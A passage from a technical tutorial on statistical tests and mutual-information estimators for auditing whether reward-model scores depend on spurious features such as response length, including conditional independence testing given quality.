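| A: hump | 1 | 0.25 |
| B: change in spread | 0.2 | 1 |

In example A, length determines the exact score, but a score of 0 leaves two possible lengths. In example B, the score determines the exact length, but length determines only the size of the score, not its sign. An auditor who calculates only the first column could easily dismiss the dependence in example B as weak. Using the larger of the two coefficients avoids this problem, and a permutation test can assess that larger value.

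A high coefficient in one direction may be an artifact of the data. In Francis Galton's 1875 measurements of 700 sweet peas, the coefficient is 0.11 for predicting the daughter plant's pea size from the mother's, but 0.92 for predicting the mother's from the daughter's. In the recorded data, each daughter size occurs with just one mother size. For example, all peas of size 13.77 came from mothers of size 15, and all those of size 13.92 came from mothers of size 17. Chatterjee attributes this to the way the data were collected or recorded, not to biology.

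When scores are continuous and independent of length, $\xi_n$ is approximately Gaussian with variance $0.4/n$, so testing for dependence doesn't require shuffling. With 1,000 responses, a value above 0.033 is significant at the 5% level. Because $\xi_n$ uses only ranks, it is the same whether length is measured in tokens or log tokens.

It is a poor choice for detecting weak dependence, however. Shi, Drton and Han (2020), in *On the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation*, compared it with three older rank measures as the sample grew and the dependence became weaker. The older measures could still detect dependence at rates where Chatterjee's coefficient failed. One of them, named after Blum, Kiefer and Rosenblatt, is

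$$\iint\big(F(\ell,s)-F_L(\ell)F_r(s)\big)^2\,dF_L(\ell)\,dF_r(s),$$

where $F(\ell,s)$ is the share of responses with length at most $\ell$ and score at most $s$, and $F_L$ and $F_r$ are the separate shares. This is Rényi's argument with step functions turned into a statistic, averaged over all cut-offs. For continuous data, it is also a quarter of the squared distance covariance between the ranks, scaled to run from 0 to 1. An auditor who wants a test that doesn't depend on the scale of length can therefore simply compute distance covariance on ranks. Chatterjee himself recommends $\xi_n$ mainly for measuring the strength of a relationship, not for testing whether one exists.

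### Finding where the dependence lies

After a rejection, the auditor still has to identify what kind of dependence the test detected. One way is to divide the responses into a few length groups and use MMD to compare the score distributions of each pair. In example A, the short and long groups would have identical distributions, and both would differ from the medium group. With a reward model that treats all answers above 300 words alike, only comparisons involving shorter answers would show a difference.

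The kernel also shows which scores are responsible. Sejdinovic and colleagues describe MMD as the largest difference in average between two groups that any function of limited size can produce, where the kernel defines the size. The function that achieves it, often called the witness function, is proportional to

$$f(s)=\mathbb{E}[k(s,Z)]-\mathbb{E}[k(s,W)],$$

where $Z$ is again the score of a short answer and $W$ that of a long one. It is positive around scores that are more common among short answers and negative around those more common among long ones. In the example with rare failures, where short answers scored ±1 and long ones 0.5 or occasionally −2, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of half a point gives $f(-1)=0.46$, $f(0.5)=-0.49$ and $f(-2)=-0.13$. The dip at −2 exposes the failures among the long answers, which the mean and variance concealed.

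For the full range of lengths, the equivalent is a map over length and score:

$$\frac1n\sum_i k(\ell,L_i)\,k(s,r_i)-\Big(\frac1n\sum_i k(\ell,L_i)\Big)\Big(\frac1n\sum_i k(s,r_i)\Big).$$

Positive areas contain more responses than expected under independence, and negative areas contain fewer. A hump-shaped relationship appears as a positive arch. If the spread grows with length, the long end has positive areas at the top and bottom and a negative area between them.

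Such a breakdown would help explain one puzzling result from Fein and colleagues. Their length correction strengthened one reward model's correlation with length on RewardBench 2 instead of weakening it. The correction changed the scores of short responses by less than 10% and long responses by up to 20%. Comparing the score distributions before and after the correction within each length group would show where scores rose or fell.

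The auditor can separate a change in average score from other kinds of dependence by subtracting the cross-fitted curve from the scores and running HSIC again on the residuals. If the first test rejects independence and the second doesn't, the dependence was probably mostly in the average. If both reject, the spread or shape of the scores probably changes with length, though a badly fitted curve can also make the second test reject. Plotting the residuals against length would distinguish these two causes.

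These maps and comparisons always show some pattern, even in pure noise. An auditor who tests the most striking pattern on the same responses will therefore find it significant too often. A safer procedure is to explore one half of the prompts, write down a specific claim, such as "answers over 400 words score below −1 more often than shorter ones", and test only that claim on the other half.

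## Estimating mutual information between reward and feature

A kernel test can show that length and score are dependent, but its statistic is a poor measure of how strong the dependence is. Mutual information is 1 bit both when length changes the average score and in example B, where length changes only the spread of the scores, but distance correlation was much lower in example B.

Mutual information measures how much knowing the length of a response reduces uncertainty about its score. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(r)=-\sum_s p(s)\log p(s)$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin flip. Mutual information is the entropy of the score minus the average entropy that remains once the length is known:

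$$I(L;r)=H(r)-H(r\mid L)=\sum_{\ell,s}p(\ell,s)\,\log\frac{p(\ell,s)}{p(\ell)\,p(s)} .$$

Base-2 logarithms give mutual information in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats. For continuous scores, an integral replaces the sum. The formula is symmetric, so length carries as much information about the score as the score does about length. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger note in *Estimating Mutual Information* that mutual information is zero only when the two variables are independent.

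In example A, a third of responses score 1 and the rest score 0, so the entropy of the score is 0.918 bits. Length fully determines the score, so the mutual information is also 0.918 bits. In example B, four scores are equally likely, so the entropy is 2 bits. Knowing the length leaves two equally likely scores, which have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit. In the example with rare failures, where tests of the mean and variance missed the dependence, short and long answers never receive the same score, so the mutual information is also 1 bit.

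As with the maximal correlation, a large mutual information doesn't mean that the dependence matters. In the earlier example where even lengths always come with even scores, length and score share exactly 1 bit.

Two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$ have a mutual information of $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$ nats, so a correlation of 0.3 gives 0.047 nats. Conversely, a Gaussian pair with mutual information $I$ in nats has a correlation of $\sqrt{1-e^{-2I}}$. The equivalent correlation is 0.85 for example A and 0.87 for example B.

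### Comparing reward models with different scales

Any one-to-one rescaling of the score or the feature leaves mutual information unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether a reward model gives scores from −20 to 30 or from 0 to 1. If a rescaling doubles the width of some range of scores, the joint density and the density of the score both halve there, and the ratio inside the logarithm stays the same. An auditor can therefore pass one model's scores through a logistic function, or replace the token count with its logarithm, without changing the mutual information. The correlation ratio and HSIC don't have this property.

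Mutual information does not show the direction of the dependence. It is unchanged by one-to-one rescaling, including reversing the sign of every score, so a reward model that favours long answers can have the same mutual information as one that penalises them. The auditor still needs the plots of the mean and spread to tell the two models apart.

Adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt changes the mutual information in a table pooled across prompts, because it does not rescale all the rewards in the same way. Two reward models that rank the answers to every prompt identically can therefore have different mutual information with the feature. Centring the rewards within each prompt removes this difference.

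Because rounding isn't one-to-one, it can only reduce the reward's mutual information with a feature. A judge that gives whole-number grades from 1 to 10 can't share more than 3.3 bits with any feature, and a choice between two answers can't share more than 1 bit. A judge may therefore have lower mutual information with a feature than a reward model does merely because its output is coarser.

### Counting responses in bins

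The simplest estimator divides the lengths into $J$ bins and the scores into $K$ bins and puts the observed shares into the formula:

$$\hat I=\sum_{i,j}\frac{n_{ij}}{n}\,\ln\frac{n\,n_{ij}}{n_i\,n_j},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of responses in length bin $i$ and score bin $j$, and $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the totals.

Kraskov and colleagues distinguish two sources of error in binned estimates. First, binning discards detail, which lowers the value. For example, if reward plotted against length is a symmetric hump and the auditor uses only two length bins, split at the peak, both bins have the same distribution of scores and the binned mutual information is zero. Second, using observed shares in place of probabilities usually raises the estimate, because chance makes some cells too full and others too empty even when length and score are independent.

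The size of this upward bias follows from a standard result. Under independence, a Taylor expansion of the logarithm gives

$$2n\hat I\;\approx\;\sum_{i,j}\frac{(n_{ij}-n_in_j/n)^2}{n_in_j/n},$$

which is Pearson's chi-squared statistic. Its average is about $(J-1)(K-1)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat I]\approx\frac{(J-1)(K-1)}{2n}.$$

With 20 by 20 bins and 2,000 responses, the binned estimate is biased upward by about $361/4{,}000=0.09$ nats. A reward model whose scores are independent of length would therefore appear to share almost twice as much information with length as two Gaussian variables with correlation 0.3 share with each other.

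Fewer bins reduce the bias and make a weak, smooth dependence easier to detect. The next table is for 2,000 responses. The last column gives the chance that a test at the 5% level detects a Gaussian dependence with correlation 0.1, calculated with the chi-squared approximation.

| Bins | Average estimate under independence (nats) | Standard deviation | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.004 | 0.0014 | 71% |
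| 10 × 10 | 0.020 | 0.0032 | 39% |
| 20 × 20 | 0.090 | 0.0067 | 18% |

A narrow hump would favour smaller bins, for the same reason that it favours a smaller kernel bandwidth.

An auditor could subtract the theoretical bias, but Kraskov and colleagues warn that the first correction term is often not enough. The bias approximation is also unreliable when many cells hold only one or two responses. In the extreme case where each of the $n$ responses has its own length bin and its own score bin, the estimate is $\ln n$ regardless of the data.

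### Shuffling as a baseline

Shuffling the scores among the responses and recomputing the estimate shows what the estimator returns when there is no dependence. The average over a few hundred shuffles is the baseline, and the same shuffles provide a permutation test. With 20 by 20 bins and 2,000 responses, the shuffled estimates would be around 0.09 nats, give or take 0.007. A dependence equivalent to a correlation of 0.3 would give about 0.14 nats. The test would detect it, but the figure to report is the excess over the baseline, roughly 0.05 nats.

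Subtracting the baseline works well only for weak dependence, because the bias changes as the dependence grows. Suppose the responses in each length bin all fall into one score bin that no other length bin shares. No cells are then wrongly filled, so the estimate isn't inflated, and subtracting 0.09 nats would make it too low. This error is small compared with the true value of $\ln 20=3.0$ nats, but it means that small differences between two strongly biased reward models may not be real.

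### Distances to nearest neighbours

Kraskov and colleagues avoid fixed bins by letting the data set the resolution. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Rescale length and score to have a variance of 1.
2. For each response $i$, find the distance $d_i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The distance between two responses is the larger of their gap in length and their gap in score.
3. Count the other responses whose length is within $d_i$ of response $i$, and call this number $n_L(i)$. Count those whose score is within $d_i$, and call it $n_r(i)$.
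4. Combine the counts over all $n$ responses:

$$\hat I=\psi(k)+\psi(n)-\frac1n\sum_i\big[\psi(n_L(i)+1)+\psi(n_r(i)+1)\big].$$

The digamma function $\psi$ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so each response contributes roughly $\ln\frac{k\,n}{n_L n_r}$. Suppose there are 1,000 responses and $k=3$. If 30 responses are close in length and 100 are close in score, the expected number close in both under independence is $30\times100/1{,}000=3$. The search found three, so the contribution is about zero. If only 15 are close in length and 40 in score, the expected number is 0.6. The three found are five times as many, so the contribution is about $\ln 5=1.6$ nats.

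The main choice is $k$. A small $k$ resolves finer detail but makes the estimate noisier. *Evaluation of mutual information estimators on nonlinear dynamic systems* (2008) compares a large $k$ to a small number of bins, though the comparison is loose because the neighbourhoods shrink where responses are dense. Kraskov and colleagues recommend a $k$ of 2 to 4 for estimating the amount of information, but suggest much larger values for testing independence, up to about half the number of responses. A $k$ that large would blur out a narrow hump, so an auditor who suspects one should also try smaller values.

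This estimate depends on whether we measure length in tokens or log tokens, although the true mutual information does not. On one very skewed distribution, the method failed until Kraskov and colleagues took logarithms of both variables, so log tokens are the safer choice here too.

Ties are another problem, since many responses have the same token count. The counts in step 3 assume continuous data, so Kraskov and colleagues break ties by adding random noise of about $10^{-10}$ to each value. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) covers nearest-neighbour estimation for data that mix continuous and discrete values, such as log-probabilities and whole-number grades. If the feature and the grade both take only a few values, the counting formula is enough and needs no bins.

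Kraskov and colleagues found that their estimate averaged zero, within statistical error, for every pair of independent variables they simulated. They conjecture that the average is exactly zero but have no proof. This lack of observed bias is a major advantage over binned counts when dependence is weak. Strong dependence is harder to estimate because the number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with the mutual information, according to a proof by Gao and colleagues that McAllester and Stratos (2018) cite in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*.

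### Training a network to tell real pairs from shuffled ones

Bins and neighbours work poorly when a variable consists of hundreds of numbers. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, proposed a method for such cases, known as MINE, which uses a formula by Donsker and Varadhan. For any function $T$ of length and score,

$$I(L;r)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[T(L,r)\big]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(L,r)}\big].$$

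The first average is over real pairs, and the second is over pairs with shuffled scores. The two sides are equal for the best $T$, which is the logarithm of the density ratio in the definition of mutual information, plus any constant.

In example B, let $T$ be 0 for combinations that occur, such as a short answer with a score of 1, and −10 for those that don't, such as a short answer with a score of 2. The shuffled pairs are split evenly between the two kinds, so the bound is $0-\ln(\tfrac12+\tfrac12e^{-10})=0.693$ nats, or 1 bit. If $T$ could only be a multiple of $L\times r$, the bound would never exceed zero. A low value therefore never proves independence, because the function may have been too simple.

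MINE uses a neural network for $T$. At each training step it draws a batch of real pairs, shuffles the scores to make mismatched pairs, evaluates the right-hand side and adjusts the network to increase it. The batch gradient is biased because the average is inside a logarithm, and Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias with a moving average over recent batches. The auditor has to choose the network, the learning rate, the batch size and when to stop.

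The formula is a lower bound, but MINE replaces its second average with a sample average, and *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) points out that the resulting estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, which pushes the estimate up. A network that memorises its training pairs pushes it up further, so the auditor should evaluate the final network on other prompts.

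MINE's estimates also become noisy when the mutual information $I$ is high. According to *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019), their variance is at least about $(e^{I}-1)/n$ for large $n$, even with the best possible $T$. This bound is a harmless $0.05/n$ at 0.05 nats but rises to $22{,}000/n$ at 10 nats.

Belghazi and colleagues compared MINE, which trains a neural network to estimate mutual information, with the nearest-neighbour method on two Gaussian variables. When each variable had one dimension, both estimates were almost indistinguishable from the true value. MINE was clearly better when each had twenty dimensions. There is therefore little reason to train a network when auditing one score against one feature.

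### InfoNCE and its ceiling

InfoNCE turns the problem into a multiple-choice question. Given the length of one response and the scores of $K$ responses, a network has to pick the score that belongs with that length. With $f$ as the network's rating of a pair, the estimate is

$$I_{\text{NCE}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{e^{f(L_i,r_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j}e^{f(L_i,r_j)}}\right].$$

Poole and colleagues proved that this is a lower bound on mutual information. The estimate varies much less than MINE, but it can't exceed $\ln K$. The numerator is one of the $K$ terms in the denominator's sum, so the fraction is at most $K$. With a batch of 64, the estimate can't exceed 6 bits, even if the network identifies every true pair.

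The estimate also falls short below that ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, showed that for a true value of $D$ bits it can't exceed

$$D-\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{2^{D}-1}{K}\Big).$$

If the true value is 2 bits, the estimate can reach at most 1.19 bits with a batch of 4 and 1.93 bits with a batch of 64. The paper recommends adding a "none of these" option to the multiple-choice question the network answers. Without this option, the network learns the density ratio only up to an unknown factor that can differ between questions. With it, the network learns the ratio itself, and averaging the ratio's logarithm over real pairs gives an estimate without the ceiling. This version was the most accurate in the paper's experiments.

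The ceiling is irrelevant for most audits of a scalar reward. When the mutual information is 0.047 nats, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, using a batch of 64 lowers the estimate by less than 0.001 nats. The ceiling matters only when both variables carry a lot of information, for example when an auditor compares a reward model's internal representation with a detailed description of a response's style.

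### A limit on certified lower bounds

A better estimator can't remove the difficulty with large values entirely. McAllester and Stratos consider any method that takes $N$ samples and returns a number that is below the true mutual information with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. They prove that, for $N$ of at least 50, such a method returns at most

$$2\ln N+5$$

nats with at least 96% probability. For 2,000 responses, the limit is 20.2 nats, or 29 bits.

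The proof starts from the fact that mutual information between discrete variables can't exceed the entropy of either one. For any distribution with very high entropy, we can build a second one that keeps the most common values and spreads the remaining probability evenly over a limited number of rare ones. If that number is a large enough multiple of $N^2$, a sample of $N$ will almost never contain the same rare value twice, so samples from the two distributions look the same. But the second distribution has an entropy of only about $2\ln N$ plus a constant. A method whose lower bound holds for every distribution must respect that limit on the second one, so it can't return more than that for the original either.

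McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a theorem in which Belghazi and colleagues claimed that a modest number of samples was enough for accurate estimates. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) later gave error bounds for MINE that account for the network's finite size. These bounds hold only for distributions that meet certain conditions, so they don't contradict the limit.

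The limit rarely affects an audit of spurious features, because mutual information cannot exceed the feature's entropy. A feature that records whether an answer contains a hedge has an entropy of at most 0.69 nats (1 bit), and a length feature with 1,000 equally common values has 6.9 nats. However, a lower bound cannot show that dependence is small, because a bound of zero is compatible with any possible amount of mutual information.

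As an alternative without guarantees, McAllester and Stratos fit one model to the distribution of one variable alone and another to its distribution given the other variable. The difference between the two models' average log losses is the estimate. They compared this difference of entropies with the neural lower bounds on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, using batches of 128. They tuned every method's settings against the true value, so the results show each at its best (in nats):

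| True value | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE estimates cannot exceed $\ln 128=4.85$ nats. The difference-of-entropies estimator had the advantage of fitting Gaussian models to Gaussian data, although a version with the wrong family of distributions did about as well. On real text, it gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits after the pairs were shuffled, when the true value is zero. An error of about 2 bits is small compared with 120, but it is twice the information in example B, so a method that works for whole articles may be too inaccurate for a single feature.

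The same idea is easy to apply and much more precise with one score and one feature. If both models are Gaussian with constant spread and the second model's mean follows the curve in length, the estimate is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\eta^2)$, where $\eta^2$ is the correlation ratio, so it adds nothing to the earlier regression. Allowing the spread and shape to change with length too lets the estimate capture dependence like that in example B. The auditor should compute both losses on prompts that were not used to fit either model.

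### CLUB and the accuracy of its model

To show that dependence is small, or to reduce it in training, a developer would prefer an upper bound. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed one:

$$I_{\text{CLUB}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\ln p(r\mid L)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[\ln p(r\mid L)\big].$$

The contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB) is the average log-probability of the scores given their own lengths minus the average given other responses' lengths. Subtracting the mutual information from CLUB leaves the average over scores of $\ln p(r)-\mathbb{E}_L[\ln p(r\mid L)]$. This remainder is never negative, because $p(r)$ is the average of $p(r\mid L)$ over lengths, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

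The auditor doesn't know $p(r\mid L)$ and uses a fitted model $q(r\mid L)$ instead, so the guarantee no longer holds in general. Cheng and colleagues prove that the estimate is still an upper bound if the fitted joint distribution is at least as close to the real pairs as to the shuffled ones. If that condition fails, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true mutual information as long as the fitted model's error is at most $\varepsilon$. Both results depend on the model being accurate, which is difficult to verify.

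Suppose the fitted model is Gaussian with mean $m(L)$ and a constant variance $s^2$. Writing out the two averages gives

$$\hat I_{\text{CLUB}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(r,\,m(L)\big)}{s^2}.$$

This depends only on how the average score changes with length. In example B the average doesn't change, so the supposed upper bound is zero. Better models give very different answers:

| Model of the scores in example B | CLUB (nats) |
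|---|---|
| Gaussian, constant spread | 0 |
| Gaussian, spread fitted at each length | 0.28 |
| Exact distribution | infinite |
| *True mutual information* | *0.69* |

Letting the spread vary helps, but the CLUB estimate is still too low because scores of exactly ±1 or ±2 aren't Gaussian. Using the exact distribution gives an upper bound, but it is useless because shuffling creates pairs with probability zero. The bound can be loose even for a Gaussian pair. With a correlation of 0.3 and a perfectly fitted model, CLUB is 0.099 nats, about twice the true mutual information of 0.047.

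In simulations by Cheng and colleagues, CLUB had a lower mean squared error than the neural lower bounds. The simulations used 20-dimensional Gaussian variables with 2 to 10 nats of mutual information, sometimes with a cubic transformation of one variable. CLUB's fitted model was also Gaussian, with a variable spread, so it suited the data, at least without the transformation. The mutual information was far larger than most audits would encounter.

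Song and Ermon suggest checks that apply to any of these estimators:

- Independent variables should give zero.
- Processing a variable, for example by rounding the scores, should never increase the estimate.
- Joining two independent copies of the data, so that each observation holds two lengths and two scores, should double it.

None of the neural estimators tested on images passed all three checks. Those that model the distributions tended to fail when the variables shared little information, while those that compare real with shuffled pairs tended to fail when the variables shared a lot. In an audit, the reward and the feature usually share little information, so the checks with shuffled and rounded scores are the most useful.

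### Information in the score and in the hidden states

A reward model's final layer computes the score from $h$, the last of the hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the network. Because the score depends on the response only through $h$, it can't contain more information about length than $h$ does:

$$I(r;L)\;\le\;I(h;L).$$

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) relies on a version of the data processing inequality for pairs of responses in its debiasing method, which minimises CLUB on the hidden states.

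The hidden states $h$ can contain much more information about length than the score does. Suppose $h$ consists of two unrelated numbers, one for quality and one for length, and the final layer returns only the first. The hidden states then determine the length, but the score is independent of it, so neither best-of-N nor reinforcement learning on this score would favour any length. Finding length in the hidden states is therefore not evidence that the reward is biased. It does show that a different final layer could use length, which matters if a developer retrains that layer on new preferences. If the hidden states contained no information about length, the score would contain none either.

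That guarantee is hard to obtain. If no two responses have exactly the same hidden states, the hidden states identify the response and therefore its length, so $I(h;L)$ takes its maximum value even when the length is very hard to extract. The same is true of a single score with enough decimal places, but binning and nearest-neighbour methods solve the problem there by grouping thousands of responses with similar scores. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so few responses are close together, and the estimate depends largely on the network used to extract length from them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this dependence explicit by defining information as what a limited observer can extract.

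In practice, an auditor trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the hidden states. If half the responses contain a hedge and a well-calibrated probe identifies them with 90% accuracy and the same confidence each time, the hidden states contain at least 0.53 bits of information about hedging. Chance-level accuracy shows only that this type of probe failed to detect the feature. Suppose one number in $h$ is ±1 for short answers and ±2 for long ones, like the scores in example B. A linear probe can't predict length from the number's average, but a network with one hidden layer can compute its absolute value and recover the length exactly.

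## Testing for dependence after accounting for quality

A reward model that scores quality perfectly can fail every test described so far. Suppose half the answers in an audit are good and half are bad, and the model gives good answers a reward of 1 and bad ones 0. If three quarters of the good answers are long and three quarters of the bad ones are short, long answers average 0.75 and short ones 0.25. With enough data, any reasonable test will then reject independence between length and reward. Quality is a confounder, a third variable related to both.

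Ignoring quality can also hide a fault. A second reward model might give the same scores but subtract half a point from every long answer. Long and short answers would then both average 0.25 points, so the correlation between length and reward would be zero. But a long answer would always score half a point lower than a short answer of equal quality.

The relevant condition is conditional independence, which means that score and length are independent among responses of the same quality $Q$:

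$$p(r,L\mid Q)=p(r\mid Q)\,p(L\mid Q).$$

The first reward model satisfies this and the second does not.

### A formal definition of a spurious feature

Lamparth and colleagues define spurious features using the true reward $R$, the score that a response deserves, instead of the reward model's score. The definition also needs a list of features and an audit distribution, meaning the prompts and responses that the audit covers. Length is spurious if

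$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid x,\ \text{other features},\ L]=\mathbb{E}[R\mid x,\ \text{other features}] .$$

In words, once we know the prompt $x$ and the other features, length does not help to predict the average true reward.

The result depends on which features are on the list. If the list includes the number of correct facts in an answer, length may well be spurious. Without that feature, length stands in for it and counts as relevant. Lamparth and colleagues accept that length will often be relevant under their definition for this reason.

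The definition also requires that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Otherwise the other features could determine length completely, and length would automatically be classified as spurious. Features that are counts can violate this requirement, since a five-word answer has little room for exclamation marks.

The definition constrains only an average, so the spread of the true reward can still change with length. If the true reward follows example B, length is spurious by this definition, but a perfect reward model would still give long answers more variable scores, and best-of-N would rightly favour the best long answers. A change in spread therefore does not prove that the reward model is at fault, even when the feature is spurious.

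Conditioning on quality itself avoids this difficulty. If the reward model's score equals the true reward, responses of equal quality all get the same score, so no feature can be related to the score among those responses. The remaining problem is to measure quality and adjust for it.

### Adjusting for quality by regression

When each response is labeled correct or incorrect, accounting for quality is easy. The auditor runs any of the earlier tests separately on the correct and incorrect responses, shuffling scores only among responses with the same label and prompt. The permutation test then keeps its guaranteed limit on the false positive rate.

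A continuous quality score is harder, because hardly any two responses share exactly the same value. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, propose two regressions. One predicts the score from quality and the other predicts length from quality, and either can use any method that fits a curve well. With predictions $\hat r(Q_i)$ and $\hat L(Q_i)$, multiply the two residuals for each response:

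$$p_i=\big(r_i-\hat r(Q_i)\big)\big(L_i-\hat L(Q_i)\big).$$

The product is positive if a response is both longer and higher-scoring than its quality predicts. The generalised covariance measure (GCM) compares the average product $\bar p$ with the standard deviation of the products $s_p$:

$$T=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar p}{s_p}.$$

If score and length are conditionally independent and the regressions are accurate enough, $T$ is approximately standard Gaussian, so a 5% test rejects when $|T|$ exceeds 1.96.

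"Accurate enough" means that the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$. Neither regression has to be very good, because the product of their errors is what biases $T$. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 1 and each regression is off by 0.1 (root mean square). The errors can then shift $T$ by up to about $0.01\sqrt n$, which is 0.3 for 1,000 responses and 3.2 for 100,000. Regressions that are accurate enough for a small audit can therefore produce a false positive in a large one.

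Dividing by $s_p$ also protects the test when the spreads of score and length change together. Shah and Peters give an example in which $r=QN_1$ and $L=QN_2$, where $Q$, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. Score and length are independent given $Q$, but both vary more when $Q$ is far from zero. The usual partial correlation test, which correlates the residuals of two linear regressions, relies on the products of these residuals having a variance of 1. Here the variance is 3, so in a large sample a nominal 5% test rejects 26% of the time.

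The same example shows why an auditor can't simply run a distance or kernel test on the two sets of residuals. Even with perfect regressions, the residuals are dependent because both tend to be large for the same responses. A sensitive test would detect that dependence, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the reward model favours some lengths over others of equal quality.

### Two kinds of dependence that the average product misses

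If the reward peaks at medium length within every level of quality, as in example A, the positive and negative products cancel and the GCM is zero on average. Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024) simulated such a case in *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*. After they accounted for the conditioning variable, part of what remained of one variable was the square of what remained of the other. The GCM almost never detected the dependence, while kernel tests usually did.

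Opposite preferences can also cancel between levels of quality, as they did between types of prompt. For example, a reward model might favour longer responses among the bad ones (average product +1) and shorter responses among the good ones (average product −1). If the two groups are equally large, the overall average is zero.

Transforming the variables lets the GCM detect nonlinear relationships, such as a hump. Shah and Peters describe a version of the test that computes $T$ for several pairs of variables and compares the largest absolute value with a threshold. The threshold comes from simulated Gaussian variables with the same correlations as the $T$ values. An auditor could include $L$, $L^2$, $r$ and $r^2$, regressing each on quality separately. The pair $L^2$ and $r$ would reveal the hump. The auditor has to choose the transformations before looking at the data. If the dependence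 changes sign with quality, a weighted GCM can detect it by multiplying each product of residuals by a function of quality, such as +1 for bad responses and −1 for good ones.

### The kernel conditional independence test

The kernel conditional independence (KCI) test, which Kun Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2011, covers all such transformations and weights together. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, derive it from a general fact. Score and length are conditionally independent exactly when

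$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w(Q)\,\big(g(r)-\mathbb{E}[g(r)\mid Q]\big)\big(h(L)-\mathbb{E}[h(L)\mid Q]\big)\Big]=0$$

for every choice of $g$, $h$ and $w$ with finite variance. The GCM checks one choice, with $g(r)=r$, $h(L)=L$ and $w(Q)=1$. KCI uses three kernels to add up the squares of these averages over many choices, much as HSIC does without the quality term. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the responses into a training set and a test set.
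2. On the training set, regress the kernel's transformations of the score on quality, and do the same for length. Kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth curve and penalises large coefficients, can predict a whole list of transformations at once, even an infinite one.
3. On the test set, subtract the predictions from the actual transformations. For each pair of responses, compute the similarity of what remains. This gives a matrix $\tilde K$ for length and a matrix $\tilde M$ for score.
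4. Compute a third matrix $W$ that holds the similarity in quality of each pair, and average the products of matching entries:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KCI}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}W_{ij}\,\tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde M_{ij}.$$

5. Give each response a random sign, +1 or −1, multiply each term by the signs of its two responses, and recompute the average. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these values that exceed the real one.

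Step 5, the wild bootstrap, replaces the permutation test because shuffling scores across the table would also break their legitimate link with quality. Unlike a permutation test, it is only approximately valid, and the approximation relies on the regressions.

If the kernels for score and length are ordinary products, each term in the sum is $W_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$. The statistic is then large when responses of similar quality tend to have residual products of the same sign. For the earlier reward model with opposite preferences for good and bad responses, the expected statistic is 0 if $W_{ij}$ is 1 for every pair, because the terms cancel, and ½ if $W_{ij}$ is 1 only when the two responses have equal quality.

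With Gaussian kernels throughout, the population value of KCI is zero only under conditional independence.

### Why no test is valid for every distribution

Shah and Peters proved that this sensitivity has an unavoidable drawback when quality is continuous. Any test whose false positive rate is at most 5% for every conditionally independent distribution of score, length and quality has at most 5% power against every form of conditional dependence. The result holds at every sample size, even if all three variables are bounded. Tests of ordinary independence avoid this problem by using permutations.

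He and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with decimal places. Let $Q$ be a Gaussian variable and let $D$ be the digit in its thirtieth decimal place. Let the score be $r=D+\varepsilon_r$ and the length be $L=D+\varepsilon_L$, where the noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Score and length have a correlation of about 0.89, and neither appears to be related to $Q$. But $Q$ determines $D$, and once $D$ is fixed only the independent noise remains, so score and length are independent given $Q$. An auditor who didn't know to look at the thirtieth decimal place would report a strong bias.

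The proof uses a similar construction for any test. It starts with a distribution in which score and length are dependent given quality. It then writes the quality value in binary, cuts it off after many digits and appends the digits of the score. The new quality value is almost identical to the old one, so the test rejects almost as often as before. But the score can be read from the new value, so length adds no information about the score, and conditional independence holds. Since the test may reject at most 5% of the time when conditional independence holds, it can reject the original distribution at most about 5% of the time too.

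A conditional test needs an assumption to rule out dependence on tiny differences in quality, such as the thirtieth decimal of a rating, which nobody expects of a reward model. The usual assumption is that the average score and length change smoothly with quality. He et al. prove that a valid test with power would exist if the auditor knew the true averages of the transformed scores and lengths at each quality. For kernel tests, the difficulty therefore comes entirely from estimating these averages by regression.

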